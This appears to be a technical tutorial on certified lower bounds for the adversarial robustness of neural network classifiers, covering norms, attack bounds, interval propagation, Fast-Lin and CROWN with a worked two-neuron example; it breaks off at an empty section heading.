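# Certified lower bounds on adversarial robustness: what a verifier guarantees and what averaged bounds show

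## Perturbations, attacks and the smallest change that alters a prediction

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep its output when someone makes a small, deliberate change to its input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two independent findings of the early 2010s. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by adding a malicious perturbation to the input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that deep image classifiers change their prediction when an image is altered too slightly for people to notice, and named the altered images adversarial examples. Defenses followed, but better attacks broke many of them, so some researchers looked for proofs that no sufficiently small change to a given input can alter a trained network's output. *Formal Guarantees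 on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) presented the first such guarantees, as lower bounds on how much a given input must change to alter the classifier's decision.

### Scores, margins and norms

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The input is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, which usually range from 0 to 1. A neural network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin against a rival class is the predicted class's score minus the rival's. If the scores are 4.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and 1.0 for "truck", the network predicts "cat" with a margin of 1.5 against "dog" and 3.0 against "truck". The prediction stays the same as long as every margin is positive, and a tie counts as a change.

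A perturbation, written δ, is a list of numbers that an attacker adds to the input, one for each input value. Its size depends on the norm, the rule used to measure it. Three norms are most common in the literature, and they can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small color photographs, each with 32 × 32 pixels and three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. The table compares a slight change to every number in a CIFAR-10 image with a large change to a single number.

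| Norm | How it measures δ | Every value shifted by 8/255 | One value shifted from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | about 96 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | ordinary (Euclidean) length | about 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | about 0.031 | 1 |

The single-value change is about 32 times as large as the other under ℓ∞, but only about a hundredth as large under ℓ1. So a limit on ℓ∞ permits faint changes everywhere, while a limit on ℓ1 permits strong changes in a few places. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a model robust to dense perturbations can be substantially weaker against sparse ones, so a radius means little unless the norm is known. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 as the most common setting for CIFAR images. None of these norms captures human perception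 very well, but they define exactly what the attacker may do.

The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. When an input consists of two numbers, this ball is a square for ℓ∞, a disc for ℓ2 and a diamond for ℓ1.

### The true radius

An adversarial example is a perturbed version of an input that receives a different prediction from the original. An untargeted attack succeeds if the prediction changes to any other class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it changes to a class the attacker chose beforehand. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) define the minimum adversarial distortion of an input as the size of its smallest adversarial perturbation. We call this size the true radius.

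The smallest change that alters a prediction also has a targeted and an untargeted form. In *CNN-Cert*, a method for certifying convolutional networks, Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018) treat targeted robustness as a comparison between only the predicted class's score and the target's. The targeted radius is the size of the smallest perturbation that reduces the margin between these scores to zero. The untargeted radius is the smallest of the targeted radii, because the prediction changes as soon as any other class's score reaches the predicted class's.

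These definitions compare the new prediction with the old one, regardless of the correct label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise describe a certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest class-changing example, whether or not the original class was right. Scionis and colleagues instead count a perturbation as successful when the prediction differs from the true label. This gives the same distance for an input that the network classifies correctly. For a misclassified input, their distance is zero because the prediction is already wrong without any perturbation, whereas the true radius as defined above is still positive.

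### Attacks from above, proofs from below

Computing the true radius exactly is rarely practical. Most current networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For these networks the exact problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. One can usually find a lower and an upper bound on the true radius instead.

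An attack that changes a prediction gives an upper bound, called the attack bound, on the size of the smallest perturbation that can change it. If the attack used a perturbation of size 0.9, the smallest one has size 0.9 or less, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once on the perturbed input. Scionis and colleagues run a pool of attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, and for each image they keep the smallest size found, because it is the tightest upper bound.

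The lower bound requires a proof, which is harder to find than an attack because it must cover the infinitely many points in a perturbation ball. A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof; the next section explains how verifiers work. If a verifier proves that no perturbation smaller than 0.6 changes the prediction, then 0.6 is a certified radius for that input. Together with the attack above, this places the true radius somewhere from 0.6 to 0.9. A second attack that succeeds at 0.8 would reduce the upper end of that interval to 0.8, and a better proof would raise the lower end.

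A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, although in practice people treat a long, unsuccessful search as evidence of this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, lists several other reasons an attack may fail. The optimization may be badly conditioned, the chosen attack may be too weak, or the network may mask the gradients that most attacks follow to change the predicted class. Scionis and colleagues raise the same problem with benchmark scores, since a high score may come from a strong defense or a weak attack, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

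A failed proof is also inconclusive. If a verifier cannot certify a distance of 0.7, an adversarial example may exist within that distance, or the verifier's method may be too crude to rule one out. Likewise, *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains that across a test set, verifiers give a lower bound on the share of robust inputs and attacks give an upper bound.

### The linear case

For one kind of classifier the two bounds meet in a formula. A linear classifier computes each score as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Let the predicted class have score w·x + b and a rival v·x + c, where w·x means that one multiplies each input value by its weight and adds up the products. The margin is then

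m(x) = u·x + k, with u = w − v and k = b − c.

Adding δ to the input changes the margin by exactly u·δ. The attacker therefore wants u·δ as negative as possible on a limited budget, and the best choice depends on the norm:

- Under ℓ∞, move every input value by the full ε against the sign of its weight in u. The margin drops by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of u.
- Under ℓ2, move straight along −u. The margin drops by ε times the ℓ2 norm of u.
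- Under ℓ1, spend the whole budget on the input value with the largest absolute weight. The margin drops by ε times that weight, the ℓ∞ norm of u.

The norm that appears on u is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation: the largest value that u·δ can reach when δ has size 1. Hölder's inequality guarantees that no perturbation does better than the ones just listed. The smallest margin anywhere in the ball is thus m(x) − ε‖u‖\*, where ‖u‖\* stands for the dual norm of u, and it reaches zero at

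ε = m(x) / ‖u‖\*.

This is the exact radius against that rival if pixel values are unrestricted. Requiring them to stay between 0 and 1 limits the attacker's options, so it can only increase the radius. With several rivals, the radius is the smallest of their quotients. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced a well-known attack, describes the ℓ2 version geometrically as the distance from the input to the nearest flat boundary where the predicted class ties with a rival.

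The smallest perturbation that changes a prediction does not always lead to the class with the second-highest score. For a linear classifier, the radius against another class is the margin, or difference in scores, divided by the dual norm of the weight difference, which measures how fast the margin can change. In the cat example, the margins are 1.5 against "dog" and 3.0 against "truck". If the dual norms are 1 and 6, respectively, the radius is 1.5 against "dog" but only 0.5 against "truck".

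The formula also explains much of the fragility of image classifiers. Let u have 3,072 weights of 0.01 each, and let the margin be 1. Changing a single pixel value by 0.033 moves the margin by only 0.00033. Changing all of them by that amount, each in the harmful direction, moves it by about 1, which is the entire margin. The ℓ∞ radius is 1/30.72, or about 0.033, just above the customary 8/255. *From Approximation to Emergence* presents this adding up of many weak effects as the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents.

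### A small network with known radii

Networks with ReLU units are not linear, and the formula no longer applies to them as it stands. The following network is small enough to work out by hand, and it will serve as the running example. It has two input values, two ReLU units and two classes, so there is a single margin:

m(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5.

At the input (1, 0), both units output 1 and the margin is 1.5. Lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.25 reduces each unit's output to 0.25 and the margin to 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0. In the ℓ∞ norm, this change has size 0.75, so the true radius is at most 0.75.

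For the lower bound, note that ReLU(z) is never smaller than z. Replacing both ReLU terms by their arguments gives

m(x₁, x₂) ≥ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₁ − 0.5,

which is positive whenever x₁ exceeds 0.25. A perturbation smaller than 0.75 leaves x₁ above 0.25, so it cannot change the prediction. The two bounds coincide and the true radius at (1, 0) is 0.75.

The same argument shows that every input (a, 0) with a above 0.25 has true radius a − 0.25. For example, (0.5, 0) has radius 0.25 and (2, 0) has radius 1.75. The choice of norm doesn't affect these radii, because the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction alters only x₁.

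At (0, 1), the first unit outputs 1, the second outputs 0, and the margin is 0.5. While the first unit stays positive and the second stays at zero, the margin equals x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is linear with weights (1, 1). Dividing 0.5 by the dual norm of the weights gives a radius of 0.25 in ℓ∞, about 0.35 in ℓ2 and 0.5 in ℓ1. These are the true radii because the margin is never below x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, and it reaches zero at (−0.25, 0.75) for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and at (0, 0.5) for ℓ1.

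The network also shows how misleading an attack's result can be. Starting from (1, 0), an attack that varies only x₂ fails at every size, however long it runs, because the margin stays at 1.5 for every x₂ between −1 and 1 and grows beyond that range. A cruder attack that jumps to (0, 0) succeeds, since the margin there is −0.5. It yields an attack bound of 1, which is a correct upper bound but a third larger than the smallest change that alters the prediction.

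### Lower bounds that hold for every classifier

The phrase "lower bounds on adversarial robustness" also has a second meaning. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) ask how much error an attacker can force on any classifier, given the data. Suppose an image from one class and an image from another are so close that an attacker can turn both into the same third image. A classifier must give that third image a single label, so it gets at most one of the pair right under attack. If 2,000 images of each class can form 1,000 such pairs, with no image used twice, then every classifier errs under attack on at least 1,000 of the 4,000 images, or a quarter.

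Bhagoji and colleagues carried out this pairing for classes 3 and 7 of three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They measured the distance between every two images from opposite classes, marked the pairs no further apart than twice the attacker's ℓ2 budget, and used a matching algorithm to find the largest set of marked pairs that share no image. They compared the resulting minimum error with the error of networks trained to resist attacks. The gap between the two widened as the budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. The robust training no longer converged at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends this line of work from counting errors to other loss functions, including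 cross-entropy, which most training procedures minimize.

Such a bound limits how low any classifier's error under attack can be, so a higher value is worse. It depends on the dataset and the attacker's budget, not on any trained network. A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that changes one network's prediction at a given input, so larger is better. Neither value determines the other. If the minimum error is zero, some classifier withstands every permitted attack on those images, but a particular network may still have tiny true radii on all of them.

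## How a verifier computes a certified radius

Most methods for certifying a radius combine a test with a search. In the test, a verifier tries to prove that every margin stays positive throughout the perturbation ball of a fixed radius ε. Brau and colleagues define a verifier by this task and let it answer "unknown" when it finds no proof. The search repeats the test at different values of ε and keeps the largest ε that passes.

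An exact test would find the smallest margin anywhere in the ball. For a linear classifier, the formula in the previous section gives this minimum directly, but for most ReLU networks the exact computation takes too long. A verifier instead computes a lower bound on the smallest margin. If this bound is positive, the smallest margin is too, so the prediction cannot change within the ball. The methods below compute the bound in different ways, but each is sound because its approximations never overestimate the smallest margin.

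The running example is again the small network with margin

m(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5

at the input (1, 0), where the margin is 1.5. We use the ℓ∞ norm, so x₁ ranges from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and x₂ from −ε to ε. For any ε up to 1, the smallest margin in this ball is 1.5 − 2ε, which reaches zero at the true radius of 0.75.

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

The simplest method bounds how fast the margin can change. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance ε changes the margin by at most Lε. A perturbation smaller than m(x)/L therefore lowers the margin by less than m(x), so the margin stays positive and m(x)/L is a certified radius. Computing this radius requires no search.

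The hard step is finding L. No efficient algorithm computes the smallest valid L for an arbitrary network, as Kuang, Xu and colleagues note in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026). *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy and colleagues, 2013) describes an easily computed substitute, which bounds each layer separately and multiplies the results.

When two inputs differ by δ, a linear layer multiplies this difference by its weight matrix W, and the constant terms cancel. The size of the difference therefore grows by at most a factor of ‖W‖, the operator norm of W. A ReLU cannot move two numbers further apart. After all the layers, the difference is at most ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … times its original size. This product is therefore a valid L. It may exceed the smallest valid L, which makes the certified radius smaller but still correct.

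The operator norm depends on how we measure perturbations. For ℓ2, it is the largest singular value of the matrix. For ℓ∞, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The example's first layer has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its output layer has the single row (1, 1). Both layers have an ℓ∞ norm of 2, so L = 2 × 2 = 4 and the certified radius is 1.5/4 = 0.375, half the true radius. Both have an ℓ2 norm of √2, so in ℓ2 L = √2 × √2 = 2 and the certified radius is 1.5/2 = 0.75, which happens to equal the true radius.

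Rescaling the weights can also change the product, even when the network still computes the same function. Suppose we divide the first ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10. The network's output stays the same for every input, but the first layer now has rows (0.1, 0.1) and (1, −1), with norm 2, and the output layer has the row (10, 1), with norm 11. The product rises from 4 to 22, and the certified radius drops from 0.375 to about 0.068.

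Kuang and colleagues show that such rescaling can make the product arbitrarily large for any ReLU network. They also searched for a scaling that makes it smaller. For a three-layer network trained on MNIST, the search reduced the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds, enough to increase every certified radius by 22%. A more elaborate method, based on semidefinite programming, reached 17.88 in just under five minutes.

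In deep networks, moderate layer norms multiply to a very large number. Szegedy and colleagues computed the norms of eight layers of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, and found values between 2.75 and 11. Their product is about 790,000, even without the normalization layers. They point out that a small product rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not imply that they exist.

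The product of norms covers every possible input, but a certificate only needs to cover one ball. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presents Fast-Lip, a method that computes a bound for a single ball of radius ε. It determines which ReLU units can switch on or off within the ball, then bounds the slope of the margin for the worst combination of those switches. The resulting L holds only inside the ball, so the certified radius is the smaller of m(x)/L and ε. In the example, neither unit can switch off for ε up to 0.5, so the margin is 2x₁ − 0.5 and L = 2. This gives m(x)/L = 1.5/2 = 0.75, but the certified radius is limited to 0.5 because L = 2 holds only within that ball. In a larger ball both units can switch, which raises the bound on L to 3 and gives m(x)/L = 1.5/3 = 0.5. Fast-Lip therefore certifies a radius of 0.5.

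### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic carries the whole ball through the network by keeping the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its center μ and half-width r. At the input, μ is the original value and r is ε. A linear layer with weights W and constants b then gives

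new center = Wμ + b, new half-width = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values account for the worst case, in which every incoming number moves in the direction that hurts most. A ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so one simply applies it to both ends of the interval. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

The input intervals contain all permitted values by the definition of the ball. If the intervals before a layer contain the true values, so do the new intervals after it. The output intervals therefore contain the true values too, so the lower end of the margin's interval cannot exceed the smallest margin over the ball.

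In the example, both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have center 1 and half-width 2ε, so each lies between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε. For ε up to 0.5 these values are not negative, and the ReLUs leave them alone. The lower bound on the margin is

(1 − 2ε) + (1 − 2ε) − 0.5 = 1.5 − 4ε,

which is positive as long as ε is below 0.375. For ε above 0.5 the lower ends are both zero and the bound is −0.5, so no larger ball passes either.

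The bound falls twice as fast as the true minimum, 1.5 − 2ε, because it combines values that cannot occur together. The sum x₁ + x₂ is lowest when x₂ = −ε, while x₁ − x₂ is lowest when x₂ = +ε. Intervals do not record that both neurons depend on the same x₂.

Part of this loss is easy to avoid by subtracting the scores before bounding them. Suppose one hidden neuron h lies between 0 and 3, the predicted class has score h + 1 and the rival has score h. If we bound the scores separately, they range from 1 to 4 and from 0 to 3, so the lower bound on the margin is 1 − 3 = −2. If we subtract the formulas first, h cancels and the margin is always 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the subtraction into the last linear layer and bound the margin directly, as do Weng and colleagues.

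Interval bounds are often loose for ordinary networks, but Gowal and colleagues obtained much tighter bounds by training networks with the interval bound included in the loss.

### Two lines around each ReLU

A linear relaxation bounds each neuron by linear functions of the network's inputs, so it keeps track of shared inputs, which intervals do not. If two neurons depend on x₂ with opposite signs, their x₂ terms can cancel. The verifier gets these linear bounds by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines.

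Let z be the input to a ReLU, and let l and u be lower and upper bounds on z over the ball. If l is at least zero, the ReLU outputs z exactly. If u is at most zero, it outputs 0. The verifier needs an approximation only when l is negative and u is positive, in which case the neuron is called unstable.

For an unstable neuron, the upper line joins the two end points of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upward, so a straight line between two of its points cannot pass below it on the way. The slope of this line is u/(u − l). In Fast-Lin, the main method of Weng and colleagues, the lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin:

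u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

The slope lies between 0 and 1. For positive z, the lower line gives a fraction of z, less than the ReLU's output of z. For negative z, it gives a negative number, while the ReLU outputs 0. Both inequalities therefore hold for every z between l and u. For example, if z ranges from −1 to 3, the slope is 0.75. At z = 0, the lower line gives 0, the upper line gives 0.75, and the ReLU outputs 0.

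The argument for the lower line works for any slope between 0 and 1, so nothing forces it to be parallel to the upper line. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, made use of this freedom in CROWN. Its lower line is αz, with a separate α for each neuron. The area between this line and the ReLU is

((1 − α)u² + αl²)/2,

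which is smallest at one of the two extremes. CROWN therefore sets α to 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise. Fast-Lin is the special case α = u/(u − l). Zhang and colleagues also cover smooth activation functions such as tanh, for which they draw tangents and chords in place of the ReLU's lines.

### Substituting backward through the layers

The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To bound it from below, the verifier replaces each output with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

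The result is a linear function of the numbers that enter the last hidden layer. Each of these is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the verifier inserts the sums, collects the terms and chooses lines for the previous layer by the signs of the new weights. Repeating this all the way back to the input gives a linear function with

a·x + c ≤ m(x) for every x in the ball.

The substitution of the weighted sums is exact. Only the lines introduce an error, and they always err downward.

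What remains is to find the smallest value of a·x + c in the ball. This is the linear case from the previous section. With x⁰ as the original input and ‖a‖\* as the dual norm of a, the minimum is

a·x⁰ + c − ε‖a‖\*.

The formula gives the exact minimum of the linear function, so this step does not loosen the bound. If this minimum is positive, the ball passes the test.

The lines require bounds l and u for every neuron, which the verifier computes in the same way. Neurons in the first layer are linear in the input, so the dual-norm formula gives their exact range. The verifier then treats each neuron in the second layer as if it were the output, substitutes back to the input and takes the minimum and maximum. It repeats this for each later layer. The bounds for each layer are valid because the lines used to compute them are built from valid bounds on the earlier layers.

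A second hidden layer shows how this works in practice. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), as before, but let the margin now be

M = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) − ReLU(h₁ − h₂) − 0.5.

At (1, 0) this is again 1.5. For ε = 0.25, the test proceeds as follows.

1. Both first-layer neurons receive values between 0.5 and 1.5, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ exactly.
2. Substitution gives h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which lies between 1.5 and 2.5. The first ReLU of the second layer therefore outputs 2x₁.
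3. Substitution also gives h₁ − h₂ = 2x₂, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The other ReLU is unstable, and its upper line has slope 0.5.
4. This ReLU has a negative weight in M, so the verifier uses the upper line, 0.5(2x₂ + 0.5) = x₂ + 0.25. Hence M ≥ 2x₁ − (x₂ + 0.25) − 0.5 = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.75.
5. At (1, 0) the linear function equals 1.25. The dual norm of its weights (2, −1) is 3, so its minimum is 1.25 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.5.

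The verifier certifies the ball, and its bound is exact because M equals 0.5 at (0.75, 0.25). Plain interval arithmetic fails to certify the same ball. It places h₁ + h₂ between 1 and 3 and h₁ − h₂ between −1 and 1, which gives a lower bound on M of 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5.

*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) also describes a compromise called CROWN-IBP, which takes l and u from interval arithmetic and carries out only the final backward substitution. In the example, the wider interval from −1 to 1 raises the upper line to x₂ + 0.5. The lower bound on M falls to 0.25, which is still enough to certify the ball.

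The full method is slower because it starts a substitution from every layer. For m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues give a running time proportional to m²n³. In 2018, the method took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

### Fast-Lin and CROWN on the running example

In the original example, both neurons receive values between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε. For ε up to 0.5, neither is unstable, so Fast-Lin and CROWN both use the exact formula m = 2x₁ − 0.5. Its minimum is 1.5 − 2ε, which is still 0.5 at ε = 0.5, whereas interval arithmetic already cannot certify the example at ε = 0.375.

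For ε above 0.5, both neurons are unstable, with l = 1 − 2ε and u = 1 + 2ε. The difference u − l is 4ε, so Fast-Lin's slope is

s = (1 + 2ε)/(4ε).

Both neurons have a positive weight in the margin, and the verifier uses their lower lines:

m ≥ s(x₁ + x₂) + s(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2s·x₁ − 0.5.

The x₂ terms cancel, which is exactly what intervals could not achieve. The smallest x₁ in the ball is 1 − ε, so the lower bound on the margin is

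(1 + 2ε)(1 − ε)/(2ε) − 0.5.

This is positive when (1 + 2ε)(1 − ε) > ε, which expands to 1 + ε − 2ε² > ε and simplifies to 2ε² < 1. Fast-Lin therefore certifies a radius of 1/√2, or about 0.707.

For CROWN, u = 1 + 2ε is larger than |l| = 2ε − 1, so both lower slopes are 1. The bound is then

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₁ − 0.5,

with minimum 1.5 − 2ε. CROWN certifies 0.75, the true radius. The choice of slope matters a great deal here. With a general slope α the minimum is 2α(1 − ε) − 0.5, so a slope of 0.8 certifies 0.6875, and with a slope of 0.5 or less no ball larger than 0.5 passes.

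On larger networks, the methods rank in the same order. Weng and colleagues compared average ℓ∞ radii over 100 MNIST images. On a two-layer network, the product of norms certified 0.0026 and Fast-Lin certified 0.031. The product deteriorates quickly with depth, and on a three-layer network it certified only 0.00007, while Fast-Lin certified 0.022. Zhang and colleagues found that switching from Fast-Lin to CROWN raised the average radius from 0.0082 to 0.0100 on a four-layer MNIST network and from 0.0013 to 0.0017 on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, but took roughly twice as long to compute.

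### Searching for the largest ε

Unlike in the linear case, one cannot solve the closed-form minimum directly for the largest passing ε, because a and c depend on ε, in addition to the explicit term ε‖a‖\*. As the ball grows, the intervals from l to u widen, more neurons become unstable and the slopes change. Weng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues therefore use bisection (binary search).

The search keeps a lower value that has passed and an upper value that has not. It tests the midpoint, which becomes the new lower value if it passes and the new upper value if it fails. An attack bound is a good starting upper value because a ball that contains an adversarial example cannot pass a sound test. The previous section gave an attack bound of 1 for the running example, so bisection with Fast-Lin starts from 0 and 1 and runs as follows.

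| ε tested | Slope of the lower lines | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | passes |
| 0.75 | 0.833 | −0.083 | fails |
| 0.625 | 0.900 | 0.175 | passes |
| 0.6875 | 0.864 | 0.040 | passes |
| 0.71875 | 0.848 | −0.023 | fails |
| 0.703125 | 0.856 | 0.008 | passes |

After six tests the certified radius is 0.703, close to Fast-Lin's limit of 0.707. Each test halves the remaining interval, so ten tests narrow it from a width of 1 to less than 0.001. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes this kind of search as the standard approach and uses a precision of 0.001 for 1,000 MNIST images.

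Every ε that passes is a valid certified radius, no matter when the search stops. The test at 0.625 is a complete proof for the ball of that size, so if time had run out after the third test, 0.625 would have been a correct, though smaller, answer. The search must return the last value that passed, not the midpoint of the remaining interval.

Bisection can miss the largest ε that passes, because a verifier may fail at one ε and pass at a slightly larger one. This can happen with CROWN, whose slopes jump between 0 and 1 as l and u change. The value bisection returns is still a valid certified radius, because the verifier has proved robustness at that ε.

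The verifier must recompute l and u whenever ε increases. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 1 in a small ball, so its upper line is 0.5(z + 1). If z can reach 2 in a larger ball, the ReLU outputs 2 at z = 2, but the old line gives only 1.5. The line is no longer an upper bound, so a test that uses it could pass a ball that contains an adversarial example. Values of l and u from a larger ball remain valid in a smaller one, although they are wider than necessary.

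### Several rival classes

The running example has two classes and therefore one margin. With ten classes there are nine margins, and a verifier can compute a certified radius for each. Suppose the prediction is "cat" and the two smallest certified radii are 0.5 against "truck" and 0.6 against "dog". A perturbation smaller than 0.5 keeps all nine margins positive, so the prediction remains "cat". At 0.55 the proof still rules out "dog" but not "truck". The certified untargeted radius is therefore 0.5, the minimum over all targets. It cannot exceed the true untargeted radius, because each certified targeted radius is at most the true radius for that target.

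The verifier can also test all the margins at the same ε and certify the ball only if every lower bound is positive, which needs only one search. In either case, it has to check every rival class, not just the one with the second-highest score. The averages above from Weng and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues use one randomly chosen target class per image, so they describe targeted radii.

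If a single Lipschitz constant L covers the whole list of scores, every margin has the same limit on how fast it can fall, so the verifier only has to compare the highest score with the second-highest. Brau and colleagues give the general formula, which divides the gap between these two scores by L times a factor that depends on the norm. The factor is 1 for ℓ1, √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞. Under ℓ∞, for example, a perturbation of size ε might lower the highest score by Lε and raise the second-highest by the same amount, so the gap can shrink by 2Lε. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) derives the ℓ2 version and trains networks to increase the resulting radii.

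### What a failed test means

A ball that fails the test may still be safe. In the running example, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.5 at ε = 0.5, although the smallest margin in that ball is +0.5. Fast-Lin fails at ε = 0.71875, below the true radius of 0.75. Its linear bound is lowest at points with x₁ = 0.28125, such as (0.28125, 0), but the network's margin at that point is 0.0625, so the prediction has not changed.

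*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that a complete verifier rejects a ball only if it contains an adversarial example, while a rejection from an incomplete verifier is inconclusive. Interval arithmetic, Fast-Lin and CROWN are incomplete. According to *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020), bisection on the radius can approximate the true radius to any precision with a complete verifier, but finds an underestimate with an incomplete one.

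In the annual competition for neural network verifiers, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for answering "unknown" or running out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### Current tools

Current verifiers still use this procedure but improve several of its parts. α-CROWN optimizes the lower slopes instead of setting them by a fixed rule. According to LeCates and Wu, it starts from CROWN's slopes, repeats the backward substitution and adjusts each α by gradient steps that keep it between 0 and 1. Any slopes in this range give a valid bound, so the optimization can stop at any point and the result is still sound. In the running example, the bound 2α(1 − ε) − 0.5 increases with α, so the steps would push α to 1. α,β-CROWN, which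 won the 2026 competition, combines this optimization with a search that splits unresolved problems into smaller ones. It runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and can process tens of thousands of these subproblems at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distributes the computation over several GPUs, which reduced peak memory use by 34–39% on wide networks and left the bounds identical. Verifiers also handle more types of network. In 2018, Boopathy and colleagues extended linear bounds to convolutional, pooling and residual layers. Their method was up to 17 times as fast as Fast-Lin and up to 11 times as fast as CROWN because it kept convolutions in their compact form. α,β-CROWN now also supports recurrent networks and Transformers, the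 architecture behind large language models, according to Ladner and colleagues.

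## How far the certified radius falls below the true one

A sound verifier never certifies a radius larger than the true one, but the radius it certifies may be far smaller. A program that outputs 0 for every input is sound, because a radius of 0 guarantees nothing. Weng and colleagues call this the trivial bound in their paper on Fast-Lin. To be useful, a certified radius must also be tight, meaning close to the true radius.

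One way to measure tightness is to divide the true radius by the certified one. In the running example at (1, 0), where the true radius is 0.75, this ratio is 1 for CROWN, 1.06 for Fast-Lin, 1.5 for Fast-Lip and 2 for interval arithmetic. For most real networks nobody knows the true radius, so researchers instead divide an attack bound by the certified radius, which gives a ratio at least as large as the true one.

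### Why no fast verifier is always tight

For ReLU networks, deciding whether an adversarial example exists within distance r of an input is NP-complete, a result that Weng and colleagues credit to Guy Katz and colleagues (2017), among others. The problem belongs to the class NP because a "yes" answer is easy to check by running the network on the proposed example. It is NP-complete because an algorithm that always solved it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

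Weng and colleagues proved that, for the ℓ1 norm, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true radius for every ReLU network with n neurons, unless P = NP. NP-completeness alone would not rule out such an algorithm, because some NP-complete problems have fast algorithms that come close to the exact answer. The theorem concerns the limit of large n, but for scale, ln n is about 9.2 for 10,000 neurons.

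The proof turns a known hard problem, set cover, into a robustness question. The task in set cover is to find the smallest number of sets, from a given collection, that together contain every element on a list. The network has one input per set and one hidden neuron per element. All inputs start at 0, and raising an input to 1 selects its set. A hidden neuron outputs 1 if at least one selected set contains its element, and the prediction changes only when all hidden neurons output 1. An attacker must therefore select sets that cover every element, and the ℓ1 size of the perturbation is the number of sets selected. The true radius equals the size of the smallest cover, which earlier work had shown to be hard to approximate within a factor of about ln n. This version allows only inputs of 0 and 1, and the full proof adds neurons to handle values in between.

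Fast-Lin and CROWN run in polynomial time, so if P ≠ NP there must be networks on which their certified ℓ1 radii are far below the true ones. We can't use the theorem to estimate how loose these radii are on a typical image classifier, because it concerns the worst case and its proof uses specially constructed networks.

### What a linear relaxation loses

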